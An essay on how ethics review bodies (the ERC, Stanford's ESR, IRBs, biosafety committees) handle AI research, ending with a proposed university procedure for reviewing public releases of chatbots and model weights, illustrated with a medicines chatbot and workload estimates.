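The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers and their teams in any field, also reviews the ethics of projects before paying for them. It is part of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and mostly follows that programme's review procedure.

Applicants to Horizon Europe fill in an *Ethics Issues table* and explain how they will handle any issues that apply. The table has a separate entry for AI, which covers developing, deploying or using it. It also covers potential misuse of a project's results. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) calls for a detailed risk assessment that covers "development, deployment and post-deployment". That is closer to a question about releases than anything in an American IRB form.

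After the scientific evaluation, the ERC sorts the successful proposals by how serious their ethics issues are. *How to deal with ethics requirements* (Aparisi Rey, 2025) reports that the ERC's own staff clear 73% within three weeks, and a panel of independent experts clears another 21% in seven weeks. The remaining 6% have serious or complex issues and go through a three-month full assessment. Reasons for a full assessment include issues that become significant "at scale", and the examples for AI are influence on human decisions, profiling and bias.

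In serious or complex cases, the European Research Council (ERC) can write its requirements into the grant agreement as contractual obligations, according to its *Ethics guidance*. In exceptional cases, it can make researchers change a project's scope or methods. It can also ask them to appoint an ethics adviser, and check or audit the project while it runs. Under the Horizon Europe rules, a proposal that fails a second assessment can't receive funding, as the University of Ljubljana's *Guide on Ethics Appraisal Procedure in Horizon Europe* (2026) explains to its researchers.

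A grant contract could help with releases. The ERC could require a team to submit a release plan before anyone outside the project can use its model, even if the release comes four years into the grant. The ERC already expects researchers to report significant new issues. Its example is a device that turns out after three years to be ready for tests on people, which the proposal had not foreseen. A model that unexpectedly turns out to be good enough to release is a similar case. But the ERC's checks take place during the project, and a chatbot may stay online long after the grant ends.

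The evidence on how the European process works is better than the evidence on whether it prevents harm. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* (Buljan, Pina and Marušić, 2021) covers the previous EU programme. In 1,465 ERC proposals from 2017 to 2019, applicants identified 2,826 ethics issues and experts identified 6,912. Across the ERC and two related schemes, the gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, where experts found more than three times as many issues as applicants.

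The study included only proposals that the experts had cleared with conditions, so the gap among all proposals would be smaller. Many of the issues were routine, such as work outside the EU or laboratory safety, and AI wasn't yet a separate category. Still, the result is consistent with Stanford's experience that researchers overlook a lot when they assess their own projects.

Under the old programme, the ERC attached conditions even to ordinary issues, and Buljan and colleagues found a median of eight requirements for each of these proposals. Under Horizon Europe, researchers keep the documents for ordinary issues on file and produce them if asked. Only serious or complex cases lead to obligations in the contract.

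### Can the ESR grow?

Magnus has called scale the ESR's biggest challenge. He said in 2021 that reviewing 400 or 4,000 proposals would be very different from reviewing 35 or 40. With two readers for each proposal, the first 41 needed 82 readings, and 4,000 would need 8,000. Most of the readers are professors, and Levi was already concerned about demanding too much of their time.

Reviewing proposals takes a lot of labour and can slow down grants. But when Waeiss and colleagues, who include two of the founders, returned to the problem in 2025, they described the main difficulty as expanding the programme without turning it into a compliance office or "a perfunctory 'ethics checklist.'" Their worry is reasonable, given how IRBs changed once universities hired full-time staff to document the boards' decisions.

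If a larger ESR could sort proposals in the same proportions as the ERC, its staff would clear 2,920 of 4,000 proposals (73%), outside experts would screen 840, and only 240 would need a full assessment. But this sorting relies partly on what applicants say about their own projects. The toxicity team reported its own problem, but staff might have cleared a proposal from a team that hadn't noticed the danger.

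The founders have also proposed adding ethics reviewers to existing panels. UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) notes that the CHIPS and Science Act requires the NSF to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it reviews proposals. In its letter, the Stanford group recommends that the NSF ask applicants to describe possible harms in the "broader impacts" statement, which already covers the benefits of their work. One or two extra members on each panel could then assess the answers, and the group thinks this may take less time than a separate review. This approach would reach far more researchers than HAI's grants do, but it would probably lose the exchange between panel and researchers that was decisive in the toxicity project.

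Other universities seem to have been slow to adopt the ESR. Its founders said in 2021 that they were eager to work with other universities, and James Landay of HAI expected some version of the model to become the norm. The founders' 2024 letter draws only on Stanford's experience and mentions no other university with an ESR, although an example would have strengthened their case. The programme has lasted at Stanford, where HAI required a statement for its seed grants in 2025 and in 2026, when it listed the ESR's recommendation among the criteria for choosing winners.

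Waeiss and colleagues would also like universities to count ethical conduct towards tenure and promotion, and funders to pay extra for costly safeguards. The second idea is easier to put into practice. It also suits AI releases well, because posting a model's weights costs almost nothing, while a hosted demo with a login, a working filter and someone to read the logs costs money every month.

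## Should ethics boards be given a wider remit?

Stanford set up the ESR alongside its IRB without changing the board's remit. Other reformers would rather change the remit, but they disagree about how. In early 2025, the *American Journal of Bioethics* published an article on group harm by Chapman and colleagues, along with 15 commentaries and an editorial. Some contributors wanted boards to consider more, while others wanted them to keep their present limits or leave the problem to someone else. Later that year, four researchers argued that boards already interfere far too much.

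### Widening the remit

Chapman and colleagues extend the principle of respect for persons to communities. They want investigators to look for possible harm to groups when designing a study, and boards to look for it when reviewing one. They would reconsider three parts of the Common Rule: how boards weigh risks against benefits, what researchers must tell participants, and when a board may waive consent.

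The rules on consent waivers could matter a great deal for AI. A lab that wants to train a model on ten million hospital notes can't ask every patient for consent, so it will often need a waiver, which a board can grant only if the risk to subjects is minimal. Suppose insurers could use the finished model to pick out people likely to develop an expensive disease. If the board had to count that risk, it might no longer be able to call the study minimal risk, and the lab would have to change the project or drop it.

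The article calls for public discussion and more research before anyone settles on a policy. Chapman and her co-authors explained in a reply, *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), that their main goal had been to start a discussion.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) has more practical detail. The institute and its partners held workshops in 2021 with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and interviewed eight experts. They concluded that research ethics committees should require a statement of each project's possible effects on society, including misuse. For high-risk AI projects, they also wanted several reviews instead of one. A committee would review each project early on and again before publication, when the team knows what it has built. Members could then advise on how to release the work, including whether to publish data or code that might cause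 harm. Two or three years later, the committee would check how some of the projects had turned out.

The workshop participants disagreed about what a committee should do with a worrying statement. Some thought it should be able to reject a project whose risks to society were clearly too great. Others didn't want research institutions deciding which research was appropriate on those grounds, and feared that researchers would come to see committees as police for problems that hadn't happened. This second group preferred to require a statement without judging its content. That would be easier to accept, but a team could write a poor statement and carry on with its project.

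The time and money needed are a serious objection to the institute's plan. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that repeated reviews could take several times as many hours as committee members give now, often unpaid, and it asks the British government for money to cover the extra time. According to *Embedding ethics in artificial intelligence research*, a page from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, one of the country's research councils has built the institute's recommendations into its Responsible AI programme. That programme provides funding, but it doesn't change what a university's committee may consider.

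### Keeping the limit

*Research and Reasons* (Rhodes and Blanchard, 2025), one of the commentaries on Chapman's article, defends the clause instructing US boards to disregard long-range effects.

There is a good practical case for leaving effects on society out of a board's review. A board normally compares risks and benefits for a known set of people during a study, but effects on society are not confined to a known group or period. Better face recognition might help police find a missing child in one country and a dissident in another. To decide whether the research was worthwhile, a board would have to guess about laws and governments it knows little about, and it could stop the work before anyone learned whether the guess was right. Almost any useful technique also has some imaginable bad use, so a board that wanted to refuse a project could nearly always find a reason.

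But the clause can also exclude harms that are easy to foresee, such as fraud with a voice-cloning tool. Canada and Britain have no such clause and still produce plenty of AI research. This is only weak evidence that a wider remit is harmless, because their committees may rarely use it.

### Leaving boards alone

Waeiss and colleagues share Chapman's concern about group harm but think IRBs are the wrong place to deal with it. They describe the boards as overburdened, with poorly trained members who sometimes don't know the regulations they apply. They also think boards are badly equipped to foresee later consequences or to handle the company partnerships common in AI research.

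Waeiss and colleagues also worry about how a wider remit would affect researchers, who are the only people involved at every stage of a project. An investigator who has a board's approval may feel that the ethical work is finished. The Zurich team seems to have treated its committee's approval this way, since it cited the approval in public after ignoring some of the committee's advice. They therefore want to build a research culture in which investigators take responsibility themselves, with help from processes such as the ESR.

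History gives some reason to doubt this. Respected investigators ran the studies that Henry Beecher exposed in 1966, and doctors were involved at every stage of the Tuskegee study. A researcher could also hand responsibility to an ESR panel as easily as to an IRB. A culture of responsibility may also have little influence on a student who has a model to post and no grant at stake.

### Narrowing the remit

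Morris and colleagues want boards to do less, and several of their examples come from their own careers. Peggy Mason, a neurobiologist, wanted to study a group of students who had been struck by lightning on a hiking trip, to find out whether lightning permanently changes how nerves conduct signals. The students would be on campus for only a limited time, and the board never approved the study. In another of Mason's projects, a participant named Kim, a law graduate who can't feel touch, wanted researchers to use her name in their papers. One board insisted on calling her "AA". Morris and colleagues think this violated respect for persons.

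They propose ten principles called the Mudd Code, after the auditorium at the University of Southern California where they first presented them. The principles fall into three groups:

- Transparency: boards would record their deliberations and let the public watch them, finish reviews quickly (the article suggests three weeks), put reviewers' names on their comments, and publish yearly statistics on their performance.
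- Justified claims about risk: a board would have to tie every demand to autonomy, beneficence or justice, and drop any demand it couldn't justify that way. It would follow participants' informed wishes whenever possible.
- Limits on risk reduction: boards would stop trying to eliminate all risk, and would treat risks no greater than those of daily life as effectively nonexistent. They would consult specialists when they lacked expertise, and wouldn't reopen scientific questions that other reviewers had settled.

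Morris and colleagues would also add a science advocate to every board, to argue for the value of the research.

In March 2026 the Academic Freedom Alliance, a group of American faculty members, endorsed the code and called the expansion of IRBs an "ongoing threat to academic freedom". *AFA Releases Guidance Statement on Institutional Review Boards* (2026) lists the eight members of the committee that drafted the endorsement. Morris chaired the committee and his three co-authors were on it, so the endorsement was hardly independent.

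The transparency proposals deserve support even from people who want boards to do more. If Minnesota's IRB had published its reasons for deciding that the Linux study didn't involve human subjects, critics could have challenged them much earlier. To avoid exposing unpublished ideas, a board could wait to release recordings until the work was published.

The daily-life standard fits AI less well. The risk of a new chatbot depends on what it tells people, and a faulty one can do serious harm. But because many people now talk to chatbots every day, a board could easily conclude that a study of a new one adds no risk. The code is also unclear about low-risk studies, since it puts them outside the board's mandate and then entitles them to an expedited review.

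The examples in the article mostly concern people who wanted to take part in research and boards that got in their way. They are good evidence that boards can be obstructive, but they provide little evidence about bystanders who never agreed to anything.

### Matching the review to the system

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes a middle course. The board would still review human subjects research, but its scrutiny would depend on how finished the AI system was and how much it could affect people. Researchers would first write down what the system does, who it is for, where they will use it, and which decisions must not be based on its output. The project would then go through three stages.

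1. Discovery: the system learns from existing data, and nobody acts on its output. The board checks where the data came from, whether they represent the people the system is meant for, and how the team protects privacy. At this stage researchers shouldn't claim that the system is useful in practice.
2. Validation: people look at the output and rate it but don't use it for real decisions. The board looks for evidence of accuracy, comparisons between demographic groups, and tests with hostile or ambiguous inputs.
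3. Real-world use within a study: the output now affects what happens to people. The board requires a way for people to override the system, and participants should normally know that AI is involved. The team also needs a monitoring plan that sets out when it will step in or stop, and a plan for switching the system off.

Review in stages suits software much better than a single approval before the team has built anything. For example, a lab developing a law school's eviction chatbot would train it on old housing cases in the first stage, and lawyers would grade its answers to invented questions in the second. Real tenants would rely on it only in the third. If the company that supplied the underlying model replaced that model, the lab would have to find out whether it needed a new review.

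The framework's main weakness is in what happens after the study ends. Eto and colleagues expect other "governance bodies" to decide whether a tool is safe to use outside research, and to take full responsibility for it from then on. A large hospital may well have a committee that approves clinical software, but a computer science department usually has nothing similar. The law school's chatbot could therefore pass all three stages and then go online without anyone in charge of it. The plan for switching a system off also does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

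More than 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, according to Eto and colleagues, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a three-stage model of this kind as an "emerging gold standard". But wide adoption doesn't show that the framework protects anyone. Eto and colleagues refined it in meetings with review staff, and they cite grateful comments and reports that reviewers felt more confident. They criticise an earlier set of AI questions because the Department of Veterans Affairs pilot measured reviewers' attitudes without showing that participants were better off, but their own evidence has the same weakness.

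### How well do boards do their present job?

Both sides would have a stronger case if they knew how much ethics boards protect people now. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review, none of which was a controlled trial. Sixteen discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave a measurable definition of either. About three quarters of the studies examined administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

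Some of these gaps exist for good reasons. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that a proper comparison group would have to take part in research that nobody had reviewed, which would be very hard to arrange. Studying a single board would also miss the effect of the whole system, since researchers who expect a review may never propose their worst ideas. But universities could compare two kinds of review without exposing anyone to unreviewed research. For example, they could randomly assign AI projects to the ordinary process or the three-stage one and count the problems each catches.

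*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study in which Charles Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. The panels requested changes to the consent form in 88% of cases. When a study carried more than minimal risk, 21% of the reviews didn't address ways to reduce it, and half didn't compare the risks with the benefits. Members may have made that comparison silently, but it is central to a board's job, and under a wider remit, boards would have to make it for society as well as for a study's participants.

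Ethics board review can also be slow. The Institute for Progress cites a flu vaccine trial at many hospitals, in which sites that relied on a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for the others. A chatbot study should be simpler to review than a vaccine trial, but even 81 days is longer than the Stanford team took to build Alpaca. A lab that had to wait that long to put up a demo would be tempted to do it without asking for permission.

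Boards may also lack the right expertise. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world. Only a minority reported that boards lacked expertise in general, but problems were common in unfamiliar areas, including data science and new technologies. Outside experts helped when boards consulted them, though little is known about how often boards did so. The search for studies ended in February 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so the review can't show how boards cope with chatbots now.

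### Can a board predict effects on society?

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants committees to consider these effects, but it also says that bias and misuse are hard for a single committee to predict. Nobody appears to have checked systematically whether ethics boards' predictions about AI come true. The institute's proposed follow-up after two or three years would provide some evidence, but such work is rare. Nicholls and colleagues found only two studies that followed boards or their projects over time.

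For a public release, however, reviewers can get much of the important information by testing the system. Testers can ask a health chatbot about dangerous drug combinations, for example, before anyone else uses it. It is much harder to test for the effects of widespread use, or for what strangers will build from published weights. Even so, a reviewer with a working system has a much easier task than a board trying to foresee the consequences of a research plan.

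### Does the review become political?

Critics of IRBs fear that board members will reject research because they dislike what it might show. In the 1980s the psychologist Stephen Ceci and colleagues found tentative evidence that boards were more likely to block politically sensitive studies than similar ones on less controversial topics. Honeycutt and Weiss cite this work in *How institutional review boards threaten groundbreaking research in higher ed* and argue that boards have drifted into policing ideas. Both work for FIRE, a free-speech organisation whose own studies have faced delays and complaints.

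Morris and colleagues cite interviews by Robert Klitzman, who found that board members consider long-term social harms even though the regulation forbids it. If that is common, the clause may hide political concerns more than it excludes them from reviews. A board that can't openly cite a study's social effects may instead object to the consent form.

Boards may also become stricter without intending to. David Levari and colleagues asked people to act as reviewers and judge a series of research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the participants began rejecting ambiguous ones they would have approved earlier. They weren't trained reviewers, as Honeycutt and Weiss acknowledge, so real boards might behave differently. But the same shift could occur in any committee whose job is to look for harm, including one that reviews AI.

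A wider remit seems most dangerous when it requires a board to judge the conclusions a study might support. Suppose a lab wants to use AI to estimate how immigration affects wages. One board might worry that the results would encourage hostility to immigrants, while another might worry that they would discourage enforcement of immigration law. Neither board should be able to stop the study for that reason. Checking whether a chatbot gives tenants the right deadline is far less political, though reviewers could still disagree about which of the chatbot's opinions were offensive.

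### Would a separate body do better?

A new university committee wouldn't have to follow the long-range effects clause and could include people who understand machine learning. But it would probably depend on the same busy professors, and its university would have the same reputation to protect. Waeiss and colleagues warn that new regulatory bodies often communicate poorly with existing ones and apply rules unevenly. Eto and colleagues doubt that universities without Stanford's resources could run something like the ESR efficiently.

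Google's experience shows how a separate review can go wrong. In 2020 the company began asking researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before publishing on certain sensitive topics, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. In at least three reported cases, it told researchers to "strike a more positive tone". A university committee that included lawyers and press officers might well do the same. Separating a review from the IRB solves the problem of the clause, but the review's independence depends on who conducts it and what they may consider.

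### How far does academic freedom protect a release?

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) objects to letting institutional review boards (IRBs) forbid research because their members think its risks outweigh the value of its likely results. The AAUP wrote that "there could hardly be a more obvious potential threat to academic freedom", and noted that the regulations don't provide for an appeal. It doesn't want to abolish IRBs but, according to *Report researchers need more approval discretion*, it wanted researchers to be able to exempt from review behavioural and social studies that pose minimal risk, or that consist entirely of speech or writing "freely engaged in, between subject and researcher".

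A lawsuit in Tennessee is testing a similar argument. Idil Issak, a doctoral student in anthropology, wanted to interview Ethiopian domestic workers in the United Arab Emirates. She says the University of Tennessee's ethics board repeatedly made her revise the project and asked for letters about its "cultural appropriateness". In *Issak v. University of Tennessee First Amended Complaint* (2025), her lawyers argue that requiring her to get permission for interviews violates her right to free speech. The trial is due in May 2027, according to *Student sues after U. Tennessee rejects research due to ‘cultural appropriateness’* (2026), an article in The College Fix, a conservative news site about universities.

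The defendants reply that the requirement concerns a project's risks and purpose rather than speech. They add in their *Reply in Support of Defendants Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that Issak wants to act in the university's name without letting it review her plans. The second argument seems stronger for a chatbot on a university website than for a conversation between two people. Visitors may trust the chatbot because of the university's name, and the university may be responsible if the chatbot injures them.

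Academic freedom is therefore a fairly weak objection to checking a hosted demo. If a university refuses to host an insulin chatbot until someone has tested the doses it recommends, the researchers can still study the model, publish what they find and criticise the decision. The refusal restricts a service offered to patients, who need protection whether a professor or a company provides it. Stopping the lab from studying diabetes or publishing its results would be much more serious.

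The objection is stronger against controls on code and weights, because other researchers may need the code and weights to check a paper's results. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, although what the code can do affects how far the government may regulate it. Weights are harder to describe as speech because people can't read them as they read code, but withholding them can still obstruct research. A university that wants to restrict them should have to identify a specific danger, and should consider whether gated access would be enough.

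Sometimes the release is the experiment, as with the Zurich team's accounts on Reddit. Academic freedom protects the researchers' choice of question, but even the AAUP's proposed exemption for speech wouldn't cover what they did, because the forum's members hadn't freely agreed to talk to researchers.

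## What would a review at the point of release look like?

A release review would take place after a team has a working system to test but before it opens the system to the public. Without a review, researchers may not think about misuse at that stage. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora et al., 2023) reports a 2022 survey completed by 48 language-technology researchers and practitioners, who mostly considered misuse when choosing a project or writing it up. More than three quarters thought misuse was somewhat or very important to their own research, yet almost a third did nothing to prevent it. Only 37.5% were positive about the support they got from their institutions.

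Several organisations already do part of this job, though none of them is a university office for AI releases.

### Biosafety committees

Universities already make some scientists get permission for work in their own laboratories. Since 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has had guidelines for experiments with DNA and RNA that scientists have altered or built. An institution that takes NIH money for such work must have a biosafety committee that oversees all such experiments there, whoever pays for them. The committee must have at least five members, including two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution.

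The NIH guidelines time the review according to risk. Researchers need approval before they start the riskier experiments, but they can begin many lower-risk ones on the day they notify the committee, and a lot of routine work is exempt. Institutions must report significant accidents and violations to NIH within 30 days, and some exposures immediately. Anyone can request these reports under freedom of information law, according to NIH (2026).

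NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes replacing the present guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk research, and require universities to post their committee's current membership online. The comment period closed on October 19, and the present guidelines apply until NIH adopts a new policy.

Biosafety committees depend on scientists to register their own experiments. The committees' expertise is mostly in keeping microbes inside the laboratory, which is of little help when a team plans to release its work to the public. A university could copy this structure to review AI systems, but it would need different members.

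### Dangerous biology: the policy in force in 2026

Separate federal rules cover biological research that could do great damage through misuse or an accident, and they have changed quickly. Universities had prepared procedures for a policy due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but a presidential order overtook it the day before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The White House science office approved the current policy on July 20, 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal health preparedness office, confirms that it replaces the earlier one.

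The policy bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, this includes making a biological agent more harmful or harder to treat, if the work could have "significant negative societal consequences". The policy applies to all biological agents (UCLA, 2026). American biologists therefore have to consider effects on society, which ethics boards must leave out under the Common Rule when they weigh a study's risks.

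Lead researchers must state in writing whether their project falls into the banned category. *HHS to stop funding 'dangerous' life sciences research*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a false statement can cost up to five years of federal life sciences funding, and that universities must set up a review entity and name a contact. They have until January 2027 to do so. Under the 2024 policy, universities could use their biosafety committee as the review entity, according to COGR, an association of research universities. An independent national body will also evaluate potentially dangerous projects.

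Deciding how much such a policy should cover is hard. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Broad categories also create work, and COGR expected the 2024 policy to bring a "substantial increase" in projects needing at least a first look. But a federal panel set up under a 2017 policy reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025).

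The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research places few restrictions on AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it doesn't prohibit "purely computational" research, even if the software designs new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern" is involved. A lab could therefore publish the weights of a model that designs viruses, and the policy would apply only when someone sought federal money to make one of those viruses.

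### Microsoft, the AI Security Institute and the Partnership on AI

Microsoft Research has had its own ethics review programme since 2013, and the anthropologist Mary Gray has chaired it. Bernstein and colleagues, who drew on the programme for Stanford's ESR, say it takes an anthropological approach, considering communities and societies as well as individuals, which means many more projects need review. Microsoft can require its employees to take part without waiting for a law, just as a university could. But the company is reviewing its own research, and outsiders can't easily find out what the programme has refused. The programme also grew out of the review of studies on people, so it isn't an obvious check on a model that involves no participants.

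A good programme may not be enough if researchers are in a hurry. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, by a team that included two Microsoft researchers, draws on interviews with 25 people who do research at technology companies. The interviews revealed obstacles including a culture that rewards speed, misconceptions about what societal impact means, and too little practical help.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has a Research Assurance Board that approves studies with human participants. For example, it approved the experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which chatbots persuaded people to sign real petitions. The paper names no other committee. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues,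 2026), a joint project with universities, the researchers also got approval from an ethics committee at Oxford.

The board belongs to the institute whose work it approves, and the two papers record its approval but not its membership or reasoning. *RealityTest* (2026) describes an internal committee in the institute's parent department, possibly the same board, that reviewed research ethics and data protection together. A combined review would be worth copying, since a university researcher may otherwise have to explain the same chatbot to several offices.

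In May 2021, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and charities, released advice on publishing AI research responsibly. It encouraged researchers to think about later consequences early in a project and to disclose what they know about the risks. It also suggested that research leaders praise people who identify such risks. The advice is voluntary and has no committee or formal trigger for a review.

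### Staged release and gated access

In a staged release, a team opens a system to more people, or publishes more of it, in steps. OpenAI made the idea well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator it released in four sizes between February and November, with the largest last. A university could open a hosted demo to 50 invited users, then 500, then everyone. Staging a release helps only if someone looks for problems at each step and is willing to cancel the next step.

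Gated access can fail. In early 2023 somebody posted the weights of LLaMA on the anonymous forum 4chan about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. A university should therefore assume that any weights it shares with more than a few people may become public.

Researchers can also withhold the most dangerous part of their work, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in a study they ran partly at Oxford. Across nearly 19,000 conversations, AI was more persuasive than every group of people they tested, including elite debaters. They published their code and enough data to reproduce the results, but only 24 example transcripts. The AI Security Institute doesn't allow researchers to share the rest, because they often contain personal data and because transcripts labeled with how persuasive they were could help train more persuasive models.

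This seems a reasonable compromise, though it limits what other researchers can check. The paper suggests that AI was more persuasive largely because it made more factual claims in each conversation. Other researchers can check the statistics behind that explanation, but they can't count the claims again themselves. Giving approved researchers access to the transcripts would have solved this, but the institute's policy rules out sharing them with any third party.

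### A procedure for a university

The procedure below combines parts of these models with lessons from past releases. No university appears to run it in this form.

It begins with a one-page form, which a team sends in before anyone outside the project gets access:

- What will people be able to use or download, and can the team take it back?
- Who will be able to reach it, and could they include children or people in distress?
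- Will anyone rely on it for decisions about health, law, money or safety?
- Will it contact people who haven't chosen to use it?
- What could a malicious person do with it that they can't already do with public tools?
- Does it contain or collect personal data?
- Who can switch it off, and who does so when that person is away?

A trained staff member spends about 15 minutes on the form, chooses one of three tiers, and passes the form to any other office that needs to see it, such as the ethics board or data protection.

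| Tier | Typical release | Evidence the team provides | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | A demo that identifies birds; weights of a small model for parsing grammar | The form and a description of the system's purpose and limits | A staff member, the same day |
| Short review | A hosted demo that gives a limited number of people advice on health, law or money | Tests with realistic and hostile questions, the ten worst answers, a monitoring plan | Two reviewers, at least one of them technical, within five working days |
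| Full review | Weights that could contribute to serious harm; an agent that approaches strangers; a demo for people in crisis | The same evidence, plus tests by outsiders, tests with safeguards removed, and comments from people the system could affect | A panel of five, including a specialist in the subject and someone from outside the university, within four weeks |

Reviewers can attach conditions, such as a login, a daily limit on conversations or a narrower purpose. They should refuse a release only if no condition would make it acceptable. If they refuse, they should give written reasons, and the team should be able to appeal. The decision covers only public access, so the team can still study the system and publish a paper about it.

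Every demo has a named person who can withdraw it without calling a meeting. This should be someone who will still be at the university in a year, which usually rules out a doctoral student close to finishing. A deputy and the IT department also need to be able to shut it down. Approval lasts for 12 months, and the demo goes offline if nobody renews it.

Monitoring is necessary because some effects take time to appear. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a single conversation with a chatbot had no effect on people's emotional health. But after a month of regular conversations, those who had discussed emotional matters had worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics. The difference was tiny (0.06 standard deviations) and may reflect a missed benefit rather than direct harm, but a test with one conversation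 per person would not have found it.

At a minimum, the team should read a sample of conversations each week, give users an easy way to report problems, and decide in advance what would make it close the demo. A chatbot that people might come to depend on needs more safeguards. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) recommends that chatbots used in research monitor for signs of harm and alert the researchers in real time.

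The team must come back to the office if it changes the underlying model, adds memory, removes a filter, admits a new kind of user or decides to publish the weights. It could rerun its original tests after most updates and send in the results, to avoid filing an amendment for every small adjustment. Reviewers would look at the system again only if the results got worse or its purpose or audience changed.

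### Why open weights need a stricter test

Suppose a flaw causes five dangerous answers a day. If the team notices after eight days and closes the demo, users will have received 40. If people have downloaded the system, the team can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and two years of equally heavy use of the flawed version would produce 3,650 dangerous answers.

Reviewers can accept some uncertainty about a demo, as long as the first users are few and the team is monitoring it. If the weights will be open, reviewers have to decide as if nothing could be fixed later. They should also assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so they need to know how the model behaves without its filter and hidden instructions, and after someone has spent a day training it to misbehave.

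A release can still be approved under a stricter test. Reviewers should compare the model with what people can already download, because withholding weights does little good if an equally capable model is freely available. Publishing weights also has advantages over a demo. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' questions to a university, and other researchers can look for faults the team missed. The panel should ask for test results to support any argument the team makes.

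### A medicines chatbot, as a demo and as weights

Suppose a pharmacy school and a computer science lab build a chatbot that answers patients' questions about which medicines they can take together. They adapted a freely available model using official leaflets and 2,000 questions from volunteer patients. They want to start by offering a hosted demo to adults at two clinics.

On the form, the team says that people will rely on the system for health decisions and that it can be switched off. The staff member chooses a short review. She also sends the form to the legal office, because the chatbot may count as a medical device, and to the ethics board, because the team wants to study the conversations. The demo can't open until both have answered.

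The team tests the chatbot with 3,000 questions, and pharmacists find six dangerous answers. All six concern people who take paracetamol without realising that their cold remedy also contains it. The team changes the chatbot so that it asks for the name of every product, then tests it with 3,000 new questions, in case the change fixed only the cases the team had already seen. This time the pharmacists find no dangerous answers. By a standard rule of thumb, the team can be about 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous answers is below 3 in 3,000, or one in 1,000, for questions of this kind.

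That is reassuring but not proof of safety. The reviewers allow 200 conversations a day, which is about 6,000 in the first month. At a rate of one in 1,000, six of those would still contain a dangerous answer. The reviewers therefore add some conditions:

- Patients log in through their clinic, and the chatbot keeps no memory between conversations.
- A pharmacist reads 100 random conversations a week and every one that an automatic filter flags.
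- A professor of pharmacy can withdraw the demo, and the lab manager is her deputy.
- She must do so after any answer that could have put someone in hospital.

Four months later, the team wants to switch to a newer model. It reruns the tests and finds two dangerous answers about blood thinners. The staff member sends the results to the reviewers, who keep the old model in place until the team has fixed the problem.

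The team then asks to publish the weights and fills in a new form. The staff member chooses a full review because nobody could recall copies of the weights. The panel asks for the same tests without the filter and hidden instructions, and the number of dangerous answers rises from none to 21 in 3,000. An outside tester spends a day trying to turn the model into a guide to poisoning people, but it is no more useful for this than the public model it came from. She also gets it to repeat a volunteer's question almost word for word, including the name of a rare illness.

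So deliberate misuse is a minor concern. The panel is more worried about the volunteers' privacy and about well-meaning people who might offer the model to patients without its filter. It asks the team to retrain the model on the leaflets alone and repeat the tests. For the first six months, the panel limits access to the weights to hospitals and research groups. The team must publish how often the model fails without the filter and include the test questions, so that recipients can check their own versions.

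The professor can't withdraw weights as effectively as she can withdraw the demo. She can take down the download page and ask everyone who registered to delete their copies, but they may ignore her. Monitoring is also weaker, because the team sees only what recipients choose to report. After six months the panel looks at those reports and decides whether to let everyone download the model. It could reasonably agree if there have been no serious problems, since the leaflets and the original model are already public. If the model had given dangerous answers to one question in 20 without its filter, the panel should have allowed only the demo.

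### How much work would this be?

Suppose a large university has 400 releases a year. Triage at 15 minutes each takes 100 hours. If 40 releases need a short review of three hours each and four need a full review of 40 hours each, those reviews add 120 and 160 hours. The total is 380 hours, or roughly a quarter of a full-time job. A full review of all 400 would take 16,000 hours, or about ten full-time jobs.

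These numbers are assumptions, and universities don't usually count their AI releases. The total changes as follows if one assumption is wrong:

| Change | Hours a year |
|---|---|
| None | 380 |
| Triage takes 30 minutes | 480 |
| 80 short reviews instead of 40 | 500 |
| Every reviewed system needs a second review of the same length | 660 |
| 12 full reviews instead of four | 700 |
| 800 releases, in the same proportions | 760 |
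| One of the four full reviews takes 640 hours | 980 |
| All four full reviews take 640 hours | 2,780 |

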